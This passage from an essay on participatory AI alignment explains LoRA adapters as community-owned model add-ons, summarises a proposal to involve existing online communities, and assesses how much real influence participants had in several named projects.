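The technique, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) unchanged. It replaces each chosen table of weights *W* with

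*W* + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are much narrower tables that the community trains. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, *B* and *A* contain 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The community can store this small file separately and doesn't have to hand over the data behind it.

Members who disagreed with the result could make their own version. But Peter and Devlin warn against trying to represent older working-class people by combining an add-on for older people with one for working-class people. People in both groups may have experiences that neither add-on captures, such as a particular wariness of authority, so they need to take part themselves.

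This gives a community much more power than a focus group does, at least in principle. A studio that kept a copy of the file could ignore the revocation, and the community would then need lawyers. Many communities also lack the money or skills to train an add-on. Peter and Devlin don't recommend full ownership for every system. They think a chatbot that advises voters needs some central oversight, because if each party ran its own chatbot, voters might hear only views they already held.

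*Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) proposes working with communities that already have rules and ways of settling arguments, such as Wikipedia and some Reddit forums. Researchers would start with a community's published rules and guides, so that members didn't have to explain the basics again, and then discuss the system in the community's usual meeting places. As members learned from the system's mistakes, they would update their own guides, which would be useful to them even if the researchers left.

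In one hypothetical case, members of a mental health forum can't agree on which topics are harmful. After talking it over, they decide to distinguish instead between posts about past struggles, which get a warning, and posts that encourage harmful behaviour now, which are removed. A survey asking them to rate topics would probably have missed this distinction. The discussion is a little like the one in Lin Farley's group, in that people can reach an idea none of them had at the start.

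A standing community is also harder to ignore than a panel that breaks up after two hours, because its members will still be there to notice what researchers did with their advice. Zent and colleagues insist that communities must be able to decline. The Reddit forum r/changemyview, where researchers ran an unauthorized experiment with AI-generated comments, now has guidelines for research. But written rules may reflect moderators' views more than members', and Zent and colleagues concede that discussions can amplify organizers and the most active users. They also leave open how the decisions of many separate communities would be incorporated into a large general-purpose model.

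### Signs of real influence

Mushkani offers a practical way to check claims of participation, although nobody has yet tested whether different auditors using it would reach the same conclusions. The method separates being consulted from helping to design the categories, and both from having a right to decide, veto, pause or appeal. An outsider can look for three signs based on these distinctions.

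Three things can show that participation is more than tokenism. One is that an important decision was still open when participants arrived, such as whether to build the system or how to define abuse, since almost any project can let people choose the layout of a page. Another is a published answer to each contribution, with reasons for any rejection, so that the developer can't easily pass off wilful hermeneutical ignorance as an oversight. The third is a power to revise, pause or withdraw something after the system is in use.

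These signs don't show whether the people with influence speak for the rest of their community. They do reveal large differences between the projects:

- In Chicago, the young men could object to the codes at meetings, but the papers describe no way for them to withdraw an interpretation later.
- Uli's activists could influence the definition of abuse but not the decision to build a classifier, and people can still add to the slur list but can't recall the released labels.
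- The annotators for ModelCitizens and for the study of ableist language had no reported say once they had handed in their answers.
- Mod-Guide's contributors chose which examples to explain, but depend on the researchers to change or delete an entry.
- STELA's first sessions could add themes for the next ones, but participants had no power to revise the rules.
- CALMA let participants decide which values to list, but they have no trained model to correct.
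- In the 2023 public vote, a statement's score explains why it passed or failed, but Anthropic alone chose which principle to add to Claude.
- OpenAI came closer to a published answer by reporting what it did with changes based on participants' rankings, though its own reviewers made those decisions.
- The groups in Community Models wrote their own rules and later got new versions, but it is unclear who made the changes.
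- Queerbot's users can edit what it records about them, but the paper sets out no procedure for governing the shared collection.
- The restorative justice practitioners could correct the values behind their test, but may not be the ones who judge the models' answers.
- Te Hiku's language experts held back a model they considered unacceptable, which is the clearest veto in any of these projects, though it belonged to the organization's staff and not to everyone who had recorded a phrase.
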